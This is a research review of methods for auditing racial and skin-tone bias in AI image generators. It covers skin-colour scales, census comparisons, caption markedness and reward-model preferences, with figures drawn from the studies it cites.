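Measuring skin colour seems to avoid these problems, because software can do it without assigning anyone to a group. The Fitzpatrick scale, the oldest in common use, has six types. Dermatologists developed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, mainly in White patients, and it distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers dark skin better.

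Balestri's software first evened out the contrast in each picture and removed any colour cast. It then located 468 points on the face and used them to select the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorted the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour, averaged the largest clusters, and looked for the closest match on each scale. It compared colours in CIELAB, a system that describes a colour by its lightness and its position between green and red and between blue and yellow. Distances between colours in CIELAB roughly match the differences that people see.

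The average positions on the Monk scale were:

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| an individual | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| a person | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| someone | 3.42 | 4.49 |

DeepFace labelled at least 335 of Gemini's 400 pictures of "a person" White, although their skin tone averaged 5.14, around the middle of the scale. The standard deviation was only 0.61, so most of the faces must have been close to step 5, and a few very dark ones can't explain the average. Gemini's and GPT's pictures received almost the same racial labels, but 71% of Gemini's faces were type III or IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, compared with 6% of GPT's.

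Balestri suspects that makeup affects the measured skin tone. Many of the women in the pictures wear blush or contouring, which the software measures as part of the skin, while the men more often appear in flat or cool light. These differences may explain some of the gap between the two models, but they don't explain Gemini's result for "a person". Gemini drew women just as consistently for "someone", and those faces averaged 4.49. Among GPT's prompts, "someone" produced by far the most women and the lightest average skin.

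Lighting might also explain the gap between the models, which is 1.6 Monk steps for "a person". Balestri cites experiments showing that a change in lighting, camera or background can move a face by more than one step. The software tries to correct for lighting by treating the brightest part of the background as white. If the wall behind the person is cream, the correction will make the skin look cooler than the model drew it. If a model regularly draws cream walls, this error won't average out across its portraits.

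DeepFace may also have given the White label to some light-brown faces that people would call Latino or Middle Eastern. The measurements can't distinguish this from White faces rendered in warm tones, because both would produce the same pixels.

Skin colour can't replace racial labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured the skin colour of the groups in their collection and found that it didn't distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. A generator that drew only East Asian people could therefore get the same colour score as one that drew only White people.

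But measuring colour picks up differences within a racial group that a count of faces by label would miss. Mucher and colleagues measured the lightness of the faces that Gemini had labelled Black, on CIELAB's scale from 0 to 100. The average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast.

People are poor at matching skin colour to a scale. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) had 60 volunteers place photographs of real people on the Monk scale. The photographs came from a reference set of 19 people in varied lighting, with an established answer for each. The volunteers missed by 1.46 steps on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 0.93. When Maurya and colleagues reduced the scale to three broad bands, average agreement with the reference answers (kappa) was 0.34 for the volunteers and 0.714 for GPT-5 mini. They then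 used GPT-5 mini to audit generated portraits, but acknowledge that they had tested it only on photographs.

### The objection to labelling faces by race

Some researchers object to labeling faces by race at all because it reifies race, treating a social convention as a physical property of a face. Some of the auditors share this objection. Nuria Oliver, a co-author of Wei's audit, also co-wrote a 2025 position paper that calls the categorization of race in machine learning "a flawed premise".

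Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US census categories when they drew up FairFace's list of races. They treated Latino as a race that can be judged from a face, though the term often refers to an ethnicity, and they separated Indian and Middle Eastern people because they considered them visually distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding too few photographs of them. A team in another country could reasonably have made different choices, but once the list is built into software, the labels it produces look like measurements.

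Race classifiers can also do harm outside research, because they work just as well on photographs of real people. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported in 2019 that most commercial providers had withdrawn theirs after public scandals over racial errors in image software. Free versions are still available, and auditors have a respectable use for them.

The auditors reply that they don't need the racial categories to be real. Balestri describes the classifiers as "diagnostic instruments" and says that "White" or "Black" refers to the software's output, not to anyone's identity. Wei and colleagues likewise call their four groups a measurement device.

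Mucher and colleagues also argue that the US Constitution's limits on racial classification concern sorting people to distribute benefits or burdens. Investigators have long used race to detect discrimination, for example by sending applicants of different races to the same landlord, and courts have not treated such tests as discrimination. An audit of generated portraits is even further from that kind of sorting, because it doesn't classify real people.

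This reply convincingly defends the use of perceived race. Any harm skewed portraits cause comes through the people who look at them, and those people see race in faces whether or not the categories have any biological basis. Testing whether a generator leaves a group out also requires some form of labelling.

The reply is a weaker justification for any particular list of categories, because an audit can find a group missing only if it has a category for that group. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model draws Latino faces but no Indian ones, since both count as "Others". None of the four methods has a separate category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so none of these audits would detect a generator that left out either group.

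## What names, places and jobs in the prompt change

Most portrait requests include details about the person, such as a job, home town or surname. These details don't determine a person's race, but each can act as a prompt-linked cue. Researchers studied jobs first.

### From job titles to surnames and cities

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that Luccioni and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion and other generators across about 150 occupations in 2023 and found that men and White people dominated the pictures. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, published the same year, analyzed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion pictures and found wider racial and gender disparities than exist in the real world.

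Gupta and Brown repeated this kind of audit on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 jobs and 8,000 pictures. The DeepFace software labelled 59.1% of the faces White, and the share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. Depending on the job in the prompt, the share ranged from 46.8% for social workers to 68.8% for judges. Gupta and Brown checked a sample of the software's gender labels by hand, but not its racial labels.

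Mucher and colleagues extended the method to surnames and places. Their prompts asked for "a person who works as a [job]", "a person from [place]" or "a person with the last name [surname]", such as Chen. Every prompt ended with the same instructions for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait with a neutral expression and a clean background. The team used US census data to pick 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames from those with the highest shares of each racial group. They generated 100 pictures per prompt, or 15,000 per model.

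The team compared each batch with the census figures for that job, place or surname. The reference mix changes with every prompt, so a model can't score well on all of them by matching the national average. The team has also released the audit as a public tool, the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, which runs the full set of prompts on any model available through the hosting service Replicate.

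### Three models compared with the census

The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD) between the pictures and the census.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Jobs | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

With 100 pictures per prompt, chance alone would typically produce a distance of only about 0.06, even for a racially mixed city. The gap between Flux and Imagen is too small to rank them, since a different set of 150 prompts could easily reverse it.

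Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census for all three kinds of prompt. Flux and Imagen drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few White and Hispanic people and many Asian people. It over-represented Asian people as CEOs and actors but under-represented them as nail technicians. Mucher and colleagues note that its large share of Asian faces brings its mix closer to the world's population.

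All three models drew fewer Black people than the census figures implied, and Imagen drew the fewest. Its Black share was below the census figure on every prompt where the census figure was above 5%. The labelling software classified the person as Black in only 172 of Imagen's pictures, about 1% of a full run, although the team had deliberately included jobs, places and surnames with high Black shares.

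Mucher and colleagues also report that Imagen over-represented White people "by 20%" on the job prompts, without saying whether they mean percentage points. If 60% of the people in a job are White, an excess of 20 percentage points would give 80% White faces, but a relative excess of 20% would give 72%. Percentage points are more likely, because the audit's main measure subtracts one share from another. Imagen's average distance for jobs, 0.313, fits either reading.

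To save money, the team tested the fast version of each model, and the results may not hold for the slower versions. Yin and colleagues used 32 occupation prompts to compare the skin tones produced by Stable Diffusion XL with those produced by three faster versions of it. After a correction for chance, the distance from the original was 0.111 for SDXL-Turbo and 0.038 and 0.016 for the other two, though the 0.016 could be zero.

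### Strong cues and weak ones

The surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim all produced mixes within 0.1 of the census in every model. Charles, which has a higher proportion of Black bearers, did not; the models drew too few Black people for it. Mucher and colleagues observe that surnames tend to give accurate results when they clearly indicate a national origin. Scores for surnames therefore vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in each model, roughly twice that for places.

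A simple formula shows how a cue and a prior could combine to produce this pattern. Suppose that p₀ is the model's prior, q is the racial mix of the people a word describes, and w is the strength of the cue, from 0 to 1. The generated mix is then

p(r) = (1 − w)·p₀(r) + w·q(r)

and its distance from the real mix is

TVD(p, q) = (1 − w)·TVD(p₀, q).

The distance will be small if the cue is strong, but it will also be small if the prior happens to resemble the group. Here are three invented cues for a model whose prior is 90% White, 5% Black and 5% Asian:

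| Invented cue | Real mix (White/Black/Asian) | Strength | Generated mix | Distance from real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname with a clear national origin | 3/2/95 | 0.9 | 12/2/86 | 0.09 |
| Surname common in several groups | 45/50/5 | 0.2 | 81/14/5 | 0.36 |
| Job held mostly by White people | 85/7/8 | 0 | 90/5/5 | 0.05 |

The job gets the best score even though the word has no effect, so a low distance does not prove that a model has responded to the prompt.

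Mucher and colleagues didn't test a neutral prompt, so nobody can calculate each name's true effect from their data. Comparing models with different default leanings gives some idea. Imagen draws mostly White people anyway, so an accurate result for "Schmidt" there is little evidence that the name had an effect, but in Stable Diffusion the name must have overcome a leaning away from White faces. "Kim" clearly overrode the default leanings of Imagen and Flux, while Stable Diffusion might have drawn many Asian faces without the name.

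"Charles" changed each prior much less. It is also a common first name, and many captions containing it probably refer to White men, which could weaken or even reverse the surname's effect.

The same cue can affect one model strongly and another weakly. When prompted for "a person from Baltimore", a majority-Black city, Imagen drew far too many White people, while Flux and Stable Diffusion did not. Either the city's name had less influence in Imagen, or Imagen's default racial mix was harder to shift.

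"Software developer" resembles the third row of the table. All three models came fairly close to the census, with a cumulative distance of 0.25, or about 0.08 each if that figure is a sum. But few software developers in the US are Black or Hispanic, so a model that rarely draws Black people will get the Black share about right even if it has learned nothing about the job. Imagen's Black share was most accurate for prompts where few Black people would be expected, including "Chen" and "information systems manager".

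### Accurate numbers can still carry a stereotype

A generator that matched the census would reproduce whatever exclusion shaped the census figures. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, about 5% of whom are Black. Their paper opens with an imagined third-grader who asks her school's image generator for a lawyer six times and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. A generator that showed a Black lawyer 5% of the time would still show none in six pictures about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The team doesn't recommend demographic accuracy as the goal, and leaves open whether a school should prefer pictures of the profession as it is or as it might become.

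Counting faces by race also leaves out differences in portrayal within a group. Alvero and colleagues used automated attractiveness scores and found that faces from prompts for a Nigerian person scored lower than those for a Black person, and Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic ones. The scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), so they are better evidence that the portrayals differ than of how viewers would judge the difference.

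### Income, poverty and stigma

Prompts that name low-status jobs tend to produce darker faces. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports this pattern across 30 occupations. But a job title can suggest more than status. "Auto rickshaw driver", one of the jobs with the darkest faces in the experiment by Maurya and colleagues, suggests both a low income and a part of the world where many drivers do have brown skin.

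To separate income from occupation, Maurya and colleagues held the job fixed and changed only one word. They asked for a portrait of, say, an accountant "from a high income family" or "from a low income family", and repeated this for 210 occupations. Each of three commercial generators produced one picture for each of four versions of the prompt, two for each income level. The average skin tones, on the ten-step Monk scale from lightest to darkest, were:

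| Generator | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 |

For Gemini and GPT-5, the shift is more than one and a half times the typical spread of skin tones within an income level. All of Gemini's high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale. One pair of prompts also required a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup, in case the income words were changing the styling or lighting. The gap narrowed somewhat in all three models, but this could be due to chance.

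An AI model, GPT-5 mini, rated the skin tones from the whole portrait, so clothing or other signs of poverty could have led it to rate the same skin as darker on a person who looked poor. Human ratings of the cropped faces would test this. The effect would have to be strong to explain the whole gap of 1.5 or 1.6 steps.

The experiment had no version without an income word, so it can't show whether "high" made the faces lighter, "low" made them darker, or both. With Balestri's neutral prompts, faces from the same Gemini model averaged between 4.16 and 5.14 on the Monk scale, closer to the low-income result. That would suggest "high" lightens Gemini's faces more than "low" darkens them, although Balestri used different software and named no jobs.

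For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used a neutral prompt to generate 10,000 pictures of "a person" with Stable Diffusion XL. Their classifier labelled 47% of them White and 33% Black. They then generated another 10,000 for each of several descriptions. White people dominated the pictures of "winner", "beautiful" and "intelligent", while most of the pictures of "poor" and "criminal" showed Black people. For "terrorist", the most common label was Middle Eastern, and none of the pictures showed a White person.

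The drop from 47% White to none overrides the prior at least as clearly as "Kim" does in Imagen, but here the word shifts the portraits towards a stereotype instead of a population. The comparison with the neutral prompt is imperfect because AlDahoul and colleagues added style instructions, such as "closeup headshot", only to the descriptions. But those instructions were the same for "winner" and "terrorist", so they can't explain the difference between the two.

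The widest test of such descriptions came in 2025 from Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*. They took a list of 93 stigmatised identities from psychology, including diseases, disabilities, religions and criminal records, and generated 50 pictures of each with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their neutral prompt used the same template and simply left out the identity. Software measured the lightness of the skin from 0 (black) to 100 (white):

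| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Average of the stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

Wilson and colleagues emphasise that people with stigmatised identities became darker in newer versions, which they interpret as a stronger association between stigma and dark skin. But the paper acknowledges that the neutral faces darkened almost as much. Most of the change therefore comes from a shift in the model's default skin tone. Averaged over the whole list, the words for stigma had very little effect on skin tone in any version.

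Poverty was one of a few cues that had a large effect. In version XL, it lowered the average lightness by 20 points compared with the neutral prompt, up from about 5 points in the earlier versions. There were only 50 pictures per version, but the result agrees with those for "poor" and for low-income families in the other two experiments. Pictures of Black people also became much darker between versions 2.1 and XL, with lightness falling from 45.9 to 32.7, while the neutral faces barely changed.

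The paper also reports that the two later versions drew multiracial people with dark skin, and compares this to hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. The evidence for this is weaker because Wilson and colleagues count an average lightness of 60 or less as dark, and by that standard both versions also drew the average unspecified person with dark skin.

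### Faces that resemble one another

A generator could draw the right number of Black people but give them all nearly the same face. To measure this, Mucher and colleagues used neural networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar lists. The similarity of two pictures with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

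The similarity of two pictures is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The team calculated the average similarity of pictures within a group, then subtracted their average similarity to pictures of everyone else. They call the difference the homogeneity gap. They calculated it once with a network that compares facial features and once with CLIP, which also captures style, clothing and composition.

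In all three models, pictures labelled as Black resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did. The effect was clearest in Flux, where the gap on facial features was 0.110 for Black people, even though Flux had the most varied faces overall. In Imagen and Stable Diffusion, pictures of Asian people had larger gaps on CLIP than on facial features, so they may share a style of portrait more than a type of face.

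In Imagen, the surnames Nguyen (0.239), Kim (0.237) and Tran (0.219) had some of the largest gaps for individual prompts. A name that is a strong racial cue can thus produce the right race but a narrow range of people. Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, though. If nearly everyone in the "Kim" batch is Asian and the comparison pictures show people of several races, the batch will look unusually uniform even if its faces vary as much as those of real Korean people.

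AlDahoul and colleagues avoided that problem by naming the race in the prompt and comparing pictures only within each group. They generated 1,000 faces per race with Stable Diffusion XL. Middle Eastern faces varied the least, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces varied the most. In a small sample the team examined by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and the women appeared to be wearing traditional clothing.

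The network that compares the faces could be part of the explanation. If it was trained on few Middle Eastern faces, it might miss differences that a person would see. When AlDahoul and colleagues retrained the generator on more varied photographs, the similarity of its Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41, so the measure does respond to variety within that group. But the ranking of the groups could still partly reflect the network. Running the same measure on photographs of real people would help test this, as it did for Alvero and colleagues' attractiveness scores.

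Skin tones also became more uniform in newer versions of Stable Diffusion, both for the neutral prompt and for stigmatised identities. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each face's colour was from the average for its prompt, on a scale where differences of up to about 5 are hard to see. For the neutral prompt, this distance fell from 7.98 in version 1.5 to 4.79 in version XL, similar to the 4.56 for stigmatised identities in XL.

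### The legal case for using proxies

Mucher and colleagues chose jobs, places and surnames partly because US courts and agencies already accept them as proxies, meaning neutral-looking details that correlate with race. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of employment discrimination. A lender that refuses mortgages because of an applicant's neighbourhood may be discriminating by race, and courts examine oddly shaped voting districts for the same reason. The team wants schools and other public institutions to be able to use similar evidence when choosing an image generator.

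They argue that it would be legally risky for such an institution to demand a particular racial mix instead. In a 2023 case about admissions to Harvard, the Supreme Court ruled against "racial balancing" as unconstitutional, which in that context means adjusting who is included so that the proportions match those of a wider community. A demographic target could also violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to express a message it hadn't chosen. Courts would uphold such a rule only if it were narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

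Measurement seems safer to Mucher and colleagues because it doesn't require the company to say anything about what is fair. They compare two recent cases about online platforms. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court objected to a California law that made companies assess whether their content could harm children. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), a district court declined to block a requirement that platforms disclose how their algorithms work. Mucher and colleagues think an audit of a generator's output is closer to the disclosure requirement.

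The argument for measurement is stronger than the argument against targets. The Harvard case is a poor precedent, because no applicant loses a place when a generator draws a different face. The First Amendment objection fits image generators better, but it applies to government requirements. The First Amendment doesn't prevent a company from choosing the racial mix in its own product, and would probably protect that choice.

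Using proxies also doesn't remove race from the process, since the audit still labels every face by race. Mucher and colleagues say that each institution should decide what counts as fair. But if a school district simply bought the model with the lowest TVD, it would in practice be using the census as its target.

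## How training pictures and preference scores produce a default face

Words such as "poor" or "Kim" in a prompt shift the racial mix of a generator's portraits away from its default. That default can form when the model learns from its training pictures, or later, when developers use automatic quality scores to select pictures or adjust the model.

### A face generator without a prompt

StyleGAN, a leading face generator until diffusion models replaced it, takes no prompt, so the racial mix of its faces must come from the training pictures or the method. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into pictures and a second tries to distinguish them from real photographs. Training improves both networks until the generated faces are hard to detect.

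Researchers often trained StyleGAN on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 high-resolution photographs from Flickr. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had crowd workers label a random sample of 1,000 of these photographs. The workers labelled 69% of the faces white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The FairFace photographs also came mostly from Flickr, but they include roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups, so a dataset drawn from Flickr doesn't have to be this skewed.

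Researchers trained StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 FairFace photographs to test whether it copies or exaggerates the racial mix of its training data. The sets were 80% Black and 20% white, evenly split, and 20% Black and 80% white. All three generators, and another trained on FFHQ, reproduced their training mix within the margin of error. That margin was at most about three percentage points, with about 1,000 labelled pictures per generator. The test could have missed a slight exaggeration, but it would have detected a jump from 69% to 96% white.

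The mix did change when the team used truncation, a common way to get better-looking faces from StyleGAN. The generator first converts its random numbers into an internal description of a face, w. Truncation moves that description towards the average description, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

The setting γ controls how far generated faces can differ from the average face. At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 0 every picture shows the same average face. Values in between remove the strangest results, along with some of the variety. At γ = 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to 0%, and the share of white faces rose.

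A simplified example shows why a small group can disappear so quickly. Suppose a face looks Black only if a single normally distributed number is more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, which is true of about 4% of faces. Setting γ to 0.5 halves every distance from the average, so only faces that started more than 3.5 standard deviations above it still look Black, or about one in 4,300. Real faces vary in many ways at once, but the same logic applies to any group far from the average.

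The average face depends on the training set. When Maluleke and colleagues truncated the generator trained on mostly Black faces, the share of Black faces in its output rose even further. Truncation therefore increases the share of whichever group is the majority in the training set, which in FFHQ is white people.

Raters preferred pictures truncated at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. They also judged the quality of real photographs in 1,700 comparisons between a Black person and a white person, and favoured the white face 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. No generator was involved in those comparisons, so the cause must be the raters, the photographs or both. Maluleke and colleagues mention that cameras may have captured Black faces less well and that raters may favour their own group, but they had no data on who the raters were.

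These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since diffusion models don't use this form of truncation. Their nearest equivalent is classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and usually reduces their variety. Maluleke and colleagues suggested testing whether it has the same effect on race.

### Captions that leave race out

A generator that takes prompts learns from pictures with captions, so what it draws for "a person" depends on both. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in one of the smaller LAION sets. The software labeled about 28% of them White, roughly four times the share it labeled Black, the next largest group.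 More than half the people got no race label, often because too little of them was visible, so White people were a clear majority of the rest.

A generator that copied this mix would produce mostly White faces, but far fewer than the 96% that Balestri found in commercial models. The captions could account for some of the gap. People often mention a trait only when it departs from what they consider normal, and linguists call such a trait marked. If caption writers mention race mainly for people who aren't White, most captions without a racial word will describe White people. Those captions are also the most similar to a prompt like "a photo of a person", which could push the generator further toward White faces.

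The effect can be large. Let π(r) be the share of group r in the pictures and u(r) the fraction of that group's captions that leave race out. Among captions with no racial word, the share of group r is

π(r)·u(r) / Σ π(s)·u(s)

Suppose 60% of the people in a collection of training pictures are White, and 95% of their captions don't mention race. If 50% of the captions for everyone else also leave race out, White people make up 74% of the pictures whose captions don't mention it. If only 10% leave it out, White people make up 93%. In the 10% case, a model that copied the collection perfectly would draw a White person 93% of the time when asked for "a person", although 40% of the people in its training pictures weren't White.

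The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures that scores how well a caption fits a picture by comparing their embeddings. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used it to match faces from the FairFace dataset with labels. One label was "a photo of a person", and the others added a race, as in "a photo of a Black person". The label without a race scored highest for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of the faces in each remaining group (Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian).

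*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test on three sets of faces. CLIP chose the label that named no race for 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces, so the size of the effect depends a lot on which pictures are used.

Wolfe and Caliskan couldn't trace the result to the captions because CLIP's training data isn't public, so another explanation is possible. In captions, "white" often describes a shirt or a wall, so "a photo of a white person" may be a poor match for a White face even if caption writers treat all races alike. That wouldn't explain why CLIP so rarely chose the plain label for other groups, but it could have inflated the rate for White faces.

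There is some direct evidence that descriptions of people vary with their appearance. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, recorded the perceived skin colour of 28,315 people in a widely used set of captioned photographs. They found that captions for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differed in sentiment and word choice, and that newer captioning software produced greater differences than older software. Developers who use such software to caption their training pictures could therefore increase these differences.

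Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION captions also link some groups with particular subjects. Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times their share of the whole collection. The share of Black people was 51% higher than expected, and the share of White people was 22% lower. AlDahoul and colleagues found that the words "criminal" and "terrorist" shifted Stable Diffusion XL's portraits in similar directions.

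### The dispute over amplification

Several early studies reported that image generators amplify the biases in their training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argued that much of this amplification comes from a flawed comparison. Their experiment covers gender in 62 occupations, not race, but the argument applies to any trait that captions mention unevenly.

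They measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for a job and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In their example, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. By this formula, the model amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. But many of the training captions stated the person's gender, and 40% of those pictures showed women. The prompt didn't state a gender, and among training pictures whose captions didn't either, only 10% showed women, so the model didn't amplify the imbalance relative to those pictures.

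Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions of mechanics stated the person's gender in 68% of the pictures of women and 30% of the pictures of men. A comparison of generated pictures with every training picture of a mechanic therefore includes many women whose captions, unlike the prompt, stated their gender.

Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each job with each of four prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then changed which training pictures they compared them with:

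| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as the prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 overstates how faithfully the model reproduces its data, because many of those captions specified a man or a woman, and the images matched 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a fairer estimate. It is small, but some amplification remained for two of the four standard prompts even after both corrections.

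By the same reasoning, a generator could be far more racially skewed than its training pictures without amplifying anything, as in the invented collection that goes from 60% to 93% White. The gender results alone aren't enough to conclude that this happened. Girrbach and colleagues tried to connect the LAION data with racial bias in models, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who weren't White.

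They had more success with gender. How often a word appeared with pictures of women or men predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias across more than two thousand words, both in CLIP and in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean more male or female than others. It can't show how much of a model's overall default comes from its data, because the prediction would be just as good if the model also drew 20 percentage points more men for every word.

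### Turning human choices into a score

A model trained on captioned pictures can still produce pictures that are ugly or don't fully match the prompt. Developers often try to fix this with a reward model, which takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number for quality. They use this score to filter training data, adjust the generator, choose the best of several pictures, or compare generators.

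Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. A common approach is to give pictures A and B the scores s_A and s_B and assume that a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Training then adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula treats a preference for a type of face the same way as a preference for sharp focus. If people favoured white faces 55.2% of the time, as Maluleke's raters did, a reward model that fitted their choices would score white faces about 0.21 higher on average. A gap that small rarely decides which of two pictures wins. But a program that repeatedly changes a picture to raise its score can end up changing it a lot, even if each change raises the score only slightly.

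*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used reward models for such preferences, in part by scoring matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The table shows what each model was trained on and how its scores varied with race.

| Reward model | What it learned from | Scores for matched pictures |
|---|---|---|
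| ImageReward | Rankings by annotators who first rated each picture for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | White people highest, Asian people lowest |
| HPS | Rankings of pictures from ten generators, with quality counting more than the match with the prompt | White people highest, Asian people lowest |
| PickScore | Choices between pictures by users of a web app | Smaller differences, mostly in the same direction |
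| CLIP | Web pictures and their captions, with no human rankings | Smaller differences, with Black people generally lowest |
| VQAScore | A question-answering model's estimate of whether the picture shows the text | White people above Black people for positive words, and the reverse for negative words |

The words in the prompt made little difference to how HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures. Both still ranked pictures of White people highest when the prompt described someone as "dishonest". This suggests a general preference for pictures of White people, whereas VQAScore's results look more like stereotyping.

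Some of the matched pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. But HPS and ImageReward showed the same pattern in three collections of pictures made in different ways, so small accidental differences are unlikely to explain it.

The preferences may have been in the human choices themselves. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Abdel Magid et al., 2025), a study of video generators, found that the data behind HPS and PickScore contain racial and gender preferences.

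### Optimising a face against its score

The other part of the study used reward models to change pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues worked with three open generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) that turn noise into a picture in a single step. For a given prompt x, the starting noise ε fully determines the picture G(ε, x), so the team could leave the generator alone and improve the picture by adjusting the noise. Each adjustment has the form

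ε_new = ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, x), x)]

R is the reward model's score, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the noise raises the bracketed quantity fastest. η is the step size, and λ sets how much the score counts. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator can handle. The team repeated this update 100 times per picture.

To test whether a face would change race, the researchers needed a varied set of starting faces from prompts that didn't mention race. The generators rarely produced that variety on their own, so the researchers searched for it. They first used another generator to draw, for example, an Asian woman working as a doctor. Then they looked for noise that would produce a similar person from a prompt that said only "doctor". They did this for four racial groups, two genders and 15 jobs. The search often failed for some groups, so the groups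 had unequal numbers of starting faces.

The researchers labeled each face before and after by comparing its CLIP embedding with average embeddings of real people in the Chicago Face Database, grouped by self-reported race and gender. Each face got the label of the closest average.

The prompt stayed the same throughout, and the only goal was to raise the score. With both ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that started with a Black person ended up labelled White. Across all non-White groups, 76.1% of pictures ended up labelled White with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Faces that started White nearly always stayed White.

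PickScore's main effect was instead to make pictures more sexualised, especially those of women. In a separate test with prompts that stated race and gender, the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

One objection is that the generators would have drawn mostly White people even without the reward model. The team had to search for noise that produced other faces, and almost any disturbance to such unusual noise might push the results back towards the generator's default. In that case, the skew would come from that default, and the reward model would only have disturbed the noise.

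The team also ran the experiment in reverse, setting λ to −1 so that each step lowered the score. Faces that weren't White mostly kept their labels, and with HPS and ImageReward, more faces from other groups were labelled Black afterwards. If any disturbance led back to a White default, lowering the score should have done so too. The direction of the score evidently mattered, though the generator's default may have made shifts towards White faces easier.

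The team also included a baseline that wasn't trained on pictures or people's preferences and scored pictures only on how much fine detail they contained. It is less informative than the reversed test because the main text describes it as rewarding fine detail while the appendix describes it as penalising it, and the written discussion of race doesn't compare its results with those of the reward models.

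Another weakness is that the labels come from CLIP. HPS began as a version of CLIP, so optimising for HPS could move a picture's embedding towards the White average by changing its lighting or style. None of the four labels covers Indian or Middle Eastern faces, either. Having people label a sample of the final pictures would show how many of these changes are visible. Even if a fifth of the faces labelled White under HPS were mislabelled, about 71% would still have changed.

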